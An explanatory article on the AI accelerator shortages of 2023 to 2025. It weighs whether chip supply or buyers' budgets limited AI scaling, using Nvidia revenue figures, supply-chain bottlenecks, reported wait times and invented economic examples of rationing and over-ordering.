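# The AI chip shortages of 2023 to 2025: was scaling limited by supply or by budgets?

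## What were the accelerator shortages of 2023 to 2025?

From 2023 to 2025, AI companies wanted more accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, than manufacturers delivered. The shortages began in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Buyers first waited for a single product, the H100, designed by Nvidia, and later for its successor generation, Blackwell.

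Nvidia's data centre revenue gives a rough sense of scale. Nvidia (2023) reported $4.28 billion for the three months to 30 April 2023, and Nvidia (2024) reported $22.6 billion for the same quarter a year later. Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion for August to October 2025, and for the same months of 2026 Nvidia put the figure at $107.6 billion. That is roughly a 25-fold rise in three and a half years. A shortage is a gap between what buyers want and what they get, so it can persist while both grow very fast. Revenue is a loose measure of the number of chips, since it includes networking equipment and other processors, and prices changed between generations.

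### The chip and its two jobs

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip that Nvidia first sold for video games. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a huge set of numbers called parameters, and making or using one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs suit this work because they do thousands of these calculations at a time, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

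Developers make a model by training it. They run it over a huge body of text, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjust its parameters slightly so that it predicts better, repeating this for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange their adjustments constantly, so a large training run needs thousands of accelerators on a very fast network. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and one chip or a small group can answer a user's request. Demand for training therefore tends to arrive in large blocks, while demand for inference grows with the number of users and how much they ask for.

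Clay Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (August 2023), a survey of the market, is the best contemporary account of what buyers wanted. It relies partly on anonymous cloud executives, and Pascal says that several of its numbers are guesses. For training, its sources mostly asked for H100s with InfiniBand, a fast networking technology. For inference, they cared more about performance per dollar, and some got by with older or smaller chips. One executive thought Nvidia's much cheaper A10G was enough for inference, but another replied that this had stopped being true once customers moved to larger open models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that if forced to choose between more capacity for training and more for inference, he would choose inference, though the company was short of both.

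Buyers wanted the H100 in particular for its speed, which Pascal puts at about 2.3 times that of its predecessor, the A100, in training and about 3.5 times in inference when both chips use 16-bit numbers. The H100 can also use an 8-bit format called FP8, which trades some precision for speed, and it performs better when developers link many chips together. It is less clear whether the H100 was better value. A researcher whom Pascal quotes estimated up to three times the efficiency for one and a half to two times the cost, while a cloud executive saw about the same value for money in training on either chip. A start-up racing a competitor to launch might well have chosen the faster chip even if it was no better value. Some buyers were therefore waiting for the best chip on the market, so a count of people waiting for H100s overstates how many could get no computing power at all.

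Software also kept buyers waiting for Nvidia's chips. Developers had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and one of Pascal's executives estimated that switching to chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, might cause a two-month delay. An engineer thought the delay would be far shorter. A retired chip-industry professional said AMD might not have had many chips to sell in any case.

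Pascal estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 10,000 to 25,000 A100s. Falcon-40B, a much smaller open model, took 384. Frontier compute, the computing power used to train and run the most capable models of the day, was at the upper end of that range and has since grown far beyond it.

### From designer to user

An accelerator passes through many hands before anyone trains a model on it.

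1. Nvidia designs the chip and decides each customer's allocation, the quantity that customer may buy.
2. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic die, which is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and then joins it to memory on one silicon layer in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).
3. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as stacks of chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly.
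4. Server builders such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Quanta put the finished accelerators into servers, most often eight to a machine.
5. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda that mainly rent out accelerators, buy the servers and let others use them for a fee.
6. AI developers train and run their models on the rented machines.

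Most developers in 2023 owned few accelerators. OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's, and Pascal found that start-ups generally rented too. A developer's access therefore depended on how many chips Nvidia had allotted to its cloud provider. Nvidia also considered who the end customer was, and sometimes gave a provider extra chips to supply a start-up that Nvidia favored.

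*AI chip components*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, identifies three main bottlenecks in the supply chain: advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. It describes the supply of all three as tight since 2023. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and essentially all of the capacity for CoWoS.

That concentration limits how much a buyer gains by avoiding Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, but TSMC makes both on its advanced production lines, along with AMD's, according to Epoch AI. A developer who rented TPUs instead of H100s would still have depended on much the same factories. This is a reason to treat the shortage as one of accelerators in general, even though most reporting at the time was about a single Nvidia product.

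### How the shortage unfolded

Nvidia went into 2023 recovering from a slump. Its revenue for February to April was $7.19 billion, down 13% on the year, and its gaming revenue was down 38%. When it reported these results on 24 May 2023, it forecast revenue of $11 billion for the following quarter, an increase of about half. Nvidia attributed this to a "steep increase in demand related to generative AI and large language models", according to CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, said the company was significantly increasing supply.

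It could not do so at once. One of Pascal's sources suggested that Nvidia and TSMC plan factory capacity together, perhaps a year or more ahead, and so may have underestimated what they would need. If that is right, Nvidia had settled much of its 2023 output before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The large clouds began offering H100s between March and May 2023. By August, Microsoft and Google had effectively none left for a company that wanted hundreds or thousands, and Amazon was close to running out. One supplier told Pascal that it was sold out until the end of the year. OpenAI delayed several features, including longer inputs and the ability to handle images, because it lacked chips. Some companies also ordered chips before they needed them, for fear of being unable to get them later. This over-ordering makes a queue a poor measure of how many chips buyers would have used.

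During 2024 the wait for an H100 shortened and the price of renting one fell. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose fivefold between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024, which suggests that output had grown a great deal by then. But the shortage eased more in the market for that one chip than at the factories. Early in the year Huang still told investors in an Nvidia release that demand was "surging worldwide", and according to Epoch AI the supply of the main components stayed tight throughout.

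Buyers then had to queue again for Blackwell. Production shipments began in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, for which Nvidia (2025) reported data-centre revenue of $35.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* dates the first major supply bottleneck, in packaging, to late 2024 and early 2025. It may not have been the first, because the underlying estimates begin only in 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*) and one of Pascal's sources had already named packaging as the obstacle in 2023.

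Even during the shortage, Nvidia could not sell every chip it made, because export controls removed some buyers while others were still waiting. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 accelerator to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when its data-centre revenue reached $39.1 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

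In a November 2025 release to investors, Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". As a seller, he had an incentive to report strong demand, but the size of the announced deals also suggests that demand was strong. Companies were by then describing orders by the electricity the machines would draw, and the same release listed a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI and an initial gigawatt for Anthropic.

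Supply tightened again in 2026, and the bottleneck shifted. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that hyperscalers would have spent more if they could, but there was too little factory capacity worldwide to make enough advanced logic and memory. It treats packaging and data-centre power as the constraints of earlier years. TrendForce's *AI Server Boom Reshapes Global Supply Chain*, a market report from the same year, still lists CoWoS packaging alongside HBM as under strain, so the shift may have been less complete than SemiAnalysis suggests.

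Nvidia's data-centre revenue nevertheless kept rising, from $75.2 billion in the quarter to late April (Nvidia, 2026) to $89.0 billion in the quarter to late July (Nvidia, *Quarterly Results*, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026), and Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, presented the autumn results five days later. New US export controls had just come out, but NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes her as expecting strong performance regardless, "with demand far exceeding supply".

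Nvidia's purchasing is better evidence than its executives' remarks, because it puts the company's money at risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the company had committed to $390 billion of future supply and manufacturing capacity by late October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year contracts for memory. Nvidia would be unlikely to commit that much if it expected its backlog of orders to disappear, although it could be wrong about its customers.

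| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | |
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | +427% |
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | +93% |
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | +73% |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | +66% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | +92% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | +117% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | +110% |

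Growth slowed through 2025 and then picked up. On its own, the slowdown is consistent with buyers exhausting their budgets, factories reaching capacity, or the loss of sales to China. The rebound makes exhausted budgets a less plausible explanation, at least for buyers as a group. It also shows that suppliers could raise output substantially given a year or so, so any claim about a supply limit needs to include a time period.

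### Chips or money?

The question is whether chip output or willingness to spend limited how fast AI companies added computing power. An industry is supply-limited if spending more would have bought few extra chips over the period in question. A buyer or an industry is budget-limited if more chips were available to it at the going price but it would not or could not pay for them.

Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether supply or budgets limited scaling, because it would have risen steeply in either case. Sales follow factory output when supply is the limit and customers' spending decisions when budgets are, and both roughly doubled in some years. Queues may be more direct evidence, but they also depend on how the seller sets prices. Nvidia charged a posted price, which is the price a seller asks whether or not it can serve everyone willing to pay it. Pascal thought the company was raising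 prices only part of the way towards the market-clearing price, at which the quantity buyers want equals the quantity available. A seller who charges less than that will have a queue, and over-ordering will make it longer. Electricity also matters, because a company gains little from receiving chips earlier if it has no powered building to put them in.

The answer may also differ between buyers. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the autumn quarter of 2026, up 71% from a year earlier, while sales to all other customers nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Nvidia is supporting some of that second group's growth with its own balance sheet. Tom's Hardware reports $105 billion of Nvidia credit support for a single data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. A customer with ample funds would be unlikely to need such support from its chip supplier, so finance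 was probably a constraint for some developers even in a year when the richest cloud companies could not buy all the chips they wanted.

The answer bears on whether there is a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that exists or could be obtained cheaply, and that AI developers are not yet using but could turn to quickly. If factories were making all the chips they could and developers were using all they received, there was little in reserve. If buyers were instead holding back money or leaving chips idle, the computing power behind AI could have jumped suddenly when they changed their minds.

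## How can a supply limit be told apart from a budget limit?

Almost any AI company would like more accelerators than it has, so testing for a shortage requires a narrower definition. Economists had the same problem in the 1950s, when Americans worried that they had too few engineers to keep up with the Soviet Union. *How to Define Labour Shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, describes the meanings that the economists David Blank and George Stigler considered in 1957. One was that there is less of something than an important goal requires. Blank and Stigler rejected it because it had no clear criterion, and it would not help here either, since a laboratory can always plan a larger model. "Shortage" can also mean that buyers want more than they can get at the current price while something keeps the quantity from adjusting, or that supply is growing more slowly than demand at recent prices.

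Because Nvidia sells accelerators at posted prices, the natural first question is whether buyers want more of them than they can get at the current price. Over several years, growth rates matter more.

### An invented market

In a made-up example, buyers have $24 billion to spend on accelerators this year, the seller's posted price is $30,000 per chip, and the factories can make 500,000 chips. Buyers want to spend all of their money, so at the posted price they want 800,000 chips. They get 500,000, or 62.5% of what they want, which leaves excess demand of 300,000 chips and $9 billion unspent.

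The market-clearing price is the total budget divided by output, or $48,000. If the seller charged that much, the queue would disappear and the seller would collect the other $9 billion, but buyers would get no more chips in total. LPE Project's *The Economics of Shortages* makes a similar complaint, arguing that the textbook picture of higher prices bringing more goods does not describe a shortage.

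| | Budgets | Output | Chips wanted at $30,000 | Chips sold at $30,000 | Clearing price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $24 billion | 500,000 | 800,000 | 500,000 | $48,000 |
| Budgets double | $48 billion | 500,000 | 1,600,000 | 500,000 | $96,000 |
| Output doubles | $24 billion | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | $24,000 |

If everyone's budget doubles, buyers get no extra chips and the clearing price rises to $96,000. If output doubles instead, the seller can sell 800,000 chips at the posted price. Budgets are then the limit, and 200,000 chips go unsold unless the seller cuts the price. The number sold at the posted price is always the smaller of what the factories make and what the budgets can buy at that price.

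The example assumes that buyers spend a fixed sum whatever a chip costs. Real buyers would drop out once a chip cost more than they expected to earn from it, so doubling budgets would probably not double the clearing price. The number of chips would still be the same, because the factories in the example cannot make any more.

Real factories can usually make a few more chips. Short-run supply elasticity measures how much output rises when price or orders rise, over a period too short to build a new factory. If orders double and output rises by 10%, the elasticity is 0.1. With that elasticity, the factories in the invented market would make 550,000 chips, and doubling budgets would raise the clearing price to about $87,000 instead of $96,000. An industry is supply-limited over a given period when this elasticity is close to zero.

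The elasticity also depends on who else uses the same inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. An AI company that offers more for logic wafers might take some from phone makers, but it would find few other buyers to outbid for packaging and HBM.

### Doesn't a budget always bind at some price?

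One objection is that every supply limit is really a budget limit, so there is no distinction to draw. Köllő and colleagues give the textbook version of this argument, in which Ferraris and caviar are not in short supply for a person willing to pay enough. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot get an H100 has not offered enough for one.

This goes wrong in the invented market. At $48,000 there is no queue, and every buyer has spent its whole budget. Each could truthfully report that a lack of money stopped it from buying more. But if all their budgets doubled, they would still have 500,000 chips between them. Budgets run out in any market that clears, so spent budgets don't show whether money or supply was the limit. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many more chips would be made if buyers as a group offered more.

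An industry can therefore be supply-limited without any queue, if the seller charges enough. *Shortages and the Sellers' Market* uses a stricter definition, counting only cases where people cannot get what they want "even though they have the money". In the example, that definition fits the market at $30,000 but not at $48,000, though the factories make the same number of chips at both prices. A queue is evidence of excess demand at the posted price, but showing that output could not have risen requires further evidence about the factories.

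Lamont (1997) argues in *Do "Shortages" Cause Inflation?* that price and quantity alone can't reveal a shortage, because the quantity sold is the same whether or not some buyers go without. He adds that a shortage requires both price and quantity to adjust slowly, since otherwise the seller would just make more. He mentions delivery speeds and unfilled orders as indirect signs, and also counts front-page *Wall Street Journal* articles that mentioned a shortage. The count helped to forecast monthly inflation between 1973 and 1994, even after he allowed for interest rates and the money supply. That is some reason to take contemporary reports of shortages seriously, although Lamont studied the whole American economy and many of his shortages were of oil.

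Delivery times are also hard to interpret. Carlton (1980) argued in *Modeling Price Rigidity* that a product that arrives in six months is a different good from one that arrives tomorrow, so a market can clear through longer waits while the price hardly moves. If buyers would pay $3,000 to have a chip one month sooner, a six-month wait might deter roughly as many of them as an $18,000 price rise, which equals the gap between the posted and clearing prices in the example. Carlton found that delivery lags varied more than prices in all the American manufacturing industries he examined between 1958 and 1972. In steel, the standard deviation was about 25% for the lag and 3% for the price.

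A long lead time at a steady price is therefore fairly ordinary for a manufacturer, and is not by itself evidence that the market has broken down or that the seller has made a mistake. But Carlton's argument also implies that the posted price understates what buyers give up, so the price and the wait have to be considered together.

### One buyer and all buyers

A single laboratory can get more chips by raising its budget even when the industry as a whole cannot. Suppose the seller charges the clearing price of $48,000 and one laboratory has $2.4 billion of the $24 billion, which buys it 50,000 chips. Its investors then double its budget, and nobody else's changes. The clearing price rises to $52,800, and the laboratory now gets about 91,000 chips. The extra 41,000 come from the other buyers, who are left with 409,000. If every buyer's budget had doubled, each would have got the same number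 of chips as before.

When the seller charges a posted price and rations chips, offering more money is less certain to help, because the seller decides who gets them. A rich laboratory can still pay somebody who already has chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal gave Anthropic much more computing power without adding to the world's total.

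Buying older chips does not avoid the supply limit either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia's older H200 uses the same limited manufacturing capacity as more advanced chips. One company's H200 purchases may therefore leave fewer newer chips for another company.

For frontier compute, a limit on one buyer has to be distinguished from a limit on all buyers, because the leading laboratories did not make up most of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI evidently outgrew the industry, so a limit on total output may not have held it back as much as it held back the industry as a whole.

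That cannot go on indefinitely. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's computing power, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as chip production, however much money investors give them.

This makes a company's complaint about a shortage hard to interpret. In Hungary, Köllő and colleagues found that more than 80% of industrial firms complained of a labour shortage, while the vacancies they reported came to barely 2%. Many of the complaints came from firms that paid less than the market rate. A start-up that could not get H100s in 2023 may similarly have been short of chips at a price it could afford, whereas a hyperscaler with more money could not get enough at any price Nvidia was asking. The start-up's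 experience is better evidence of its own position than of how many chips the factories could make.

### A quarter, a year and three years

Suppose budgets in the invented market double to $48 billion and stay there. A quarter later, the factories still make 500,000 chips a year, so the elasticity is zero and the clearing price is $96,000. After a year, manufacturers have found ways to make 600,000 a year, which puts the elasticity at 0.2 and the clearing price at $80,000. After three years, new production lines have raised output to 1.6 million a year. The clearing price is back at the posted price of $30,000, and the limit on purchases has shifted from supply to budgets.

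C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, according to the chip-industry site SemiWiki. He also expected TSMC's capital spending in 2026 to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027, TrendForce reports. *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives the 2026 budget as $52 billion to $56 billion, up from $40.9 billion spent in 2025.

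Within a year, a manufacturer can increase output mostly by getting more from what it already owns. TSMC was raising productivity in existing factories and converting some older production lines to a newer process. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. A new factory takes at least three years by Wei's figures, and may take five.

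Because of these delays, the date of an offer matters as well as its size. Money that arrived in the summer of 2023 could raise output very little that year, but it might have raised output in 2026 a lot if suppliers had believed that it would keep coming. Wei said that TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead. If chips were scarce in 2025, this was probably partly because few people in 2022 had planned to buy them.

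Knight, in *Cost of Production and Price Over Long and Short Periods*, observed that the forces that set a price today differ from those that set it in the long run. The economists Mason and Jayadev suggest treating a supply constraint as a limit on how fast production can change, rather than on how much can be produced. This fits accelerators well, since their output rose very quickly throughout the shortage.

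Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, used the market for engineers and scientists to explain why such a shortage lasts. When demand keeps growing, the market is always catching up with an earlier level of demand, so a shortage can persist even though everyone is adjusting. Its size depends partly on the reaction rate, their term for how fast the price rises for a given amount of excess demand.

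A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers again, goes as follows.

- Demand at any given price grows by 100,000 chips a year.
- Each $1,000 on the price closes 20,000 chips of the gap between demand and supply, because some buyers drop out and some extra output appears.
- The seller raises the price by $25 a year for every 1,000 chips of excess demand.

The gap settles at 200,000 chips. At that size, the price rises by $5,000 a year, which reduces the gap by 100,000 chips a year and offsets the growth in demand. In general, the gap settles at *g* ÷ (*k* × *s*), where *g* is the yearly growth in demand, *k* is the reaction rate in dollars a year per chip of excess demand, and *s* is the number of chips that each extra dollar on the price takes off the gap. A seller who raises prices half as fast for a given gap ends up with a gap twice as large. In this model, Nvidia's choice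 to raise its prices only part of the way would have made the shortage larger and the queue longer.

### What each explanation predicts

Over-ordering can produce the same order book as a real shortage. Suppose buyers in the invented market need only 500,000 chips, exactly what the factories can make. They have heard that the seller fills 62.5% of each order, so together they order 800,000 and receive the 500,000 they need. To the seller, demand for 300,000 chips appears to be unmet, and the buyers see 62.5% of each order filled, as they expected.

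Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang called this behavior shortage gaming in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997). (The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to swing more widely than sales.) Apple's customers regularly inflated their orders and cancelled them as soon as scarce products became available, according to *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification*, and Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on excess capacity and stock after a rush of orders for its LaserJet printers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that some of the revenue from AI chips could reverse in the same way once supply returns to normal.

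The usual size of this effect is less clear. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* used records from a grocery chain with 73 stores and found that stores rushed to stock up when the warehouse ran low. These rushes increased the measured bullwhip effect by between 6% and 19%, so most of the bullwhip effect had other causes. Accelerator buyers had longer waits and much more at stake than grocers, so they may have over-ordered more.

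A seller might also hold back output on purpose. If buyers' budgets are fixed, 800,000 chips at $30,000 and 500,000 chips at $48,000 both bring in $24 billion, and the smaller number costs less to make. But the seller has to charge the higher price to benefit, because 500,000 chips at $30,000 bring in only $15 billion. A long queue at a low posted price is therefore evidence against deliberate withholding by Nvidia, at least for short-run profit.

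A cautious supplier further up the chain is more plausible. TSMC called its capacity planning "disciplined" and its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and it would be left with expensive idle factories if AI spending collapsed. In 2026 The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* examined the planned capital spending of about 50 large suppliers and found that they were investing far less in new capacity than the hyperscalers were. In a single year, a supplier that earlier chose not to expand looks the same as one that has reached a physical limit. The difference shows only over a period long enough for the supplier to have built more.

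| Explanation | Queues | Prices | Output | Cancelled orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply limit | Long if the posted price is below the clearing price; shorten gradually as output grows | Resale and rental prices stay high until output catches up | At capacity; extra money adds little in the short run | Few, and other buyers take the places |
| Budget limit | Short; sellers have stock to spare | Discounts; resale at or below the posted price | Below capacity, and follows customers' spending | Some, when buyers' funding falls through |
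| Over-ordering | Long, then collapse suddenly | High during the scramble, then drop quickly | At capacity, then more than buyers can use | Many, as soon as chips are easy to get |
| Seller holding back output | Short if the seller charges the clearing price | High posted price, with little gap to resale prices | Below what existing or affordable factories could make | Few |

Rental prices are probably better evidence than queues, since a company that rents by the hour is paying for use and has less reason to hoard. Cancellations should be better evidence still, because buyers who inflated their orders can drop the excess once supply improves. But cancellations can understate over-ordering in a market that grows as fast as this one did. Buyers who ordered 800,000 chips when they needed 500,000 might well have needed all 800,000 by the time the chips arrived. Buyers whose contracts forbid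 cancellation would also cancel nothing, and their excess would turn up later as idle or resold chips.

If electricity were the limit, delivered chips would sit unused. Several of these explanations can be true at once. If buyers in the invented market needed 650,000 chips but ordered 800,000, half of the apparent shortfall of 300,000 would be real and half would come from over-ordering. Buyers could cancel the 150,000 extra orders and the factories would still be sold out.

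## How long did buyers wait, and how much demand went unmet?

In late 2023, a company that ordered servers containing H100s could expect to wait 36 to 52 weeks (about eight to twelve months), according to the market-research firm Omdia, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. By February 2024, the wait for an H100 had fallen from between eight and eleven months to three or four, according to the technology news site The Information, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. The two accounts of 2023 roughly agree.

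Buyers were queuing for Blackwell before Nvidia had begun shipping it in quantity. In October 2024 Joseph Moore, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, met Huang and other Nvidia executives and told clients that Blackwell was "booked out 12 months". DatacenterDynamics took this to mean that anyone who had not yet ordered would get nothing until late 2025. However, Nvidia had an interest in reporting a long queue. *Nvidia rides fierce Blackwell demand to record stock close* (Vlastelica, 2024) recounts that engineering problems had delayed Blackwell and investors had sold Nvidia's shares. The shares recovered after Huang called demand "insane" and Moore reported the bookings. The late 2025 date was also a projection, since nobody had yet waited that long. In November 2025 Nvidia claimed that cloud GPUs were sold out, which fits the projection but doesn't show how long buyers waited.

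| When | Product | Reported wait | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | H100s, in an order of 5,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 in four to five months, the rest by about six | Industry contacts, in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* |
| Late 2023 | H100 servers | 36 to 52 weeks | Omdia, in Tom's Hardware |
| February 2024 | H100s | Three to four months | The Information, in Tom's Hardware |
| October 2024 | Blackwell | Next 12 months booked | Morgan Stanley, in DatacenterDynamics |

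Pascal's figure of four to six months is much shorter than Omdia's, although the two date from only a few months apart. The wait may have grown over the autumn, but the figures probably also describe different buyers. Pascal's is the time until a start-up could log in to its chips, and most start-ups rented from a cloud company that already had an allocation. Omdia's is for servers, and Omdia reported that builders such as Dell, Lenovo and HPE could not get enough GPUs to fill their orders, while most of the supply went to the largest cloud companies. Pascal also reported that lead times were terrible for the eight-GPU machines that everyone wanted but good for four-GPU ones.

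### Why a wait is a poor measure of unmet demand

Part of any wait is production time. One of Pascal's contacts estimated that an H100 took six months from the start of production to being ready for sale, though Pascal wanted confirmation. If the estimate is right, a buyer whose chip went into production on the day of the order would have waited six months even with nobody ahead in the queue. A wait of three or four months would mean that the seller already had unclaimed chips in production.

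The wait also depends on how fast the seller delivers. In a simple queue, the wait is the backlog divided by the rate of delivery, so a seller that has orders for 600,000 chips and delivers 50,000 a month keeps a new customer waiting 12 months. If it doubles its deliveries, the wait falls to six months with the same backlog.

Omdia estimated that Nvidia sold nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s between August and October 2023. At that pace, a wait of 36 to 52 weeks for every customer would imply a backlog of 1.4 million to 2 million chips. That is probably too high, because Nvidia did not serve customers strictly in order, so a new customer's wait is a poor guide to a favored customer's. Omdia's sales estimate may also be high, because Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter as $14.5 billion, which works out to $29,000 per chip and leaves nothing for networking equipment.

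Even an accurate backlog could overstate or understate how many chips buyers could have used at once. A cloud company that plans to open a data centre next autumn orders well ahead and loses nothing if the chips arrive when the building is ready. A start-up that gave up on H100s and rented A100s still had unmet demand but was no longer in the backlog.

### The estimate of 432,000 H100s

The best-known attempt to estimate unmet demand is Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs*. In August 2023 he added up how many H100s various companies might want and got about 432,000, worth about $15 billion. He called the numbers ballpark guesses that "could be wildly overstated", though a cloud executive told him that 400,000 did not sound unrealistic.

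| Buyer | H100s wanted |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, an AI start-up | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000 or 100,000 |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle clouds, 30,000 each | 120,000 |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other private clouds | 100,000 |
| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character.ai, 10,000 each | 40,000 |
| **Total with Meta at 25,000** | **357,000** |
| **Total with Meta at 100,000** | **432,000** |

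Pascal's guess for Meta was "maybe 25k", but he added that somebody had told him Meta wanted 100,000 or more. His total adds up only with the larger number, so about a sixth of the estimate depends on hearsay.

At $35,000 per chip, 432,000 chips cost $15.1 billion and 357,000 cost $12.5 billion. Pascal reports a market price of $30,000 to $32,000 for an H100 sold as a separate card, and $360,000 to $380,000 for a typical server with eight. The server price is $45,000 to $47,500 per chip, so 432,000 H100s in servers would have cost $19 billion to $21 billion.

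Pascal also admits to some double counting, because he included both cloud providers and the companies that rent from them. Elsewhere in the article he lists who rented from whom, which allows a rough correction. The largest possible overlap is as follows.

- Microsoft wants its 30,000 chips entirely for OpenAI, which needs another 20,000 on top.
- Inflection, which used Microsoft and CoreWeave, gets its 22,000 out of the private clouds' 100,000.
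- Anthropic used Amazon and Google, and Character.ai used Google, so their 20,000 come out of those two clouds' 60,000.
- Mistral and Helsing, whose clouds Pascal does not list, also rent their 20,000 from companies already in the table.

In that case Pascal counted 92,000 chips twice. The total falls to 340,000 chips ($11.9 billion at his price) with the high figure for Meta, or 265,000 ($9.3 billion) with the low one. He also left out some buyers. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent would have wanted many H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China. Banks and trading firms were each buying hundreds or thousands of chips.

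None of these totals measures a shortage, because Pascal doesn't say when the companies wanted the chips or subtract those they were about to receive. Inflection's chief executive told him that it would have 22,000 H100s running by December, so all the chips counted for Inflection were already on their way. Pascal still summarises the result as excess demand for perhaps a few hundred thousand H100s.

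Guru3D reports an Omdia estimate that Nvidia shipped more than 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023, possibly including H800s. At that rate, Nvidia would have needed a little over four months to ship 432,000. If both estimates are about right, the companies on Pascal's list were waiting for several months of output.

But Pascal may have guessed too low for the biggest buyers. He was well connected, and he thought Microsoft and OpenAI together wanted 80,000 H100s at most. Omdia later estimated that Microsoft and Meta had each bought as many as 150,000. The richest companies evidently bought far more than he thought they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the list was mostly hype.

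### How rationing inflates orders

Some companies probably wanted more chips only because chips were scarce. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed mathematically that buyers can rationally over-order when supply is rationed. In its model, several identical shops order from a manufacturer whose output is uncertain. If orders exceed output, the manufacturer gives every shop the same fraction of its order. Each shop weighs the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. In equilibrium, where no shop can do better by changing its order alone, each shop generally orders more than it would if it were sure to receive its full order.

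A made-up case shows how this can escalate. Ten companies each need 100 accelerators, and the factory makes 800.

1. Everyone orders 100. The seller fills 80% of each order, so everyone is 20 short.
2. One company orders 125 instead. It gets about 98, and the others get 78.
3. The others catch on and order 125 too. Everyone is back to 80, but the seller now has orders for 1,250 and can fill only 64% of each.
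4. At that rate a company has to order 156 to get 100. When they all do so, the seller has orders for about 1,560 and fills 51%.

The real shortfall stays at 200 chips, while the apparent one grows from 200 to about 760. In the model, orders eventually stop growing because buyers risk receiving everything they ordered. Lee and colleagues list free returns and easy cancellation among the causes of gaming, because both remove that risk. According to Pascal, Nvidia gave larger allocations to customers who committed more money up front. That would have made it expensive to inflate an order for H100s.

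Suppliers' figures for how much demand they are meeting have the same weakness. When TSMC said it was meeting about 80% of demand, it could only have been comparing its output with what customers had asked for.

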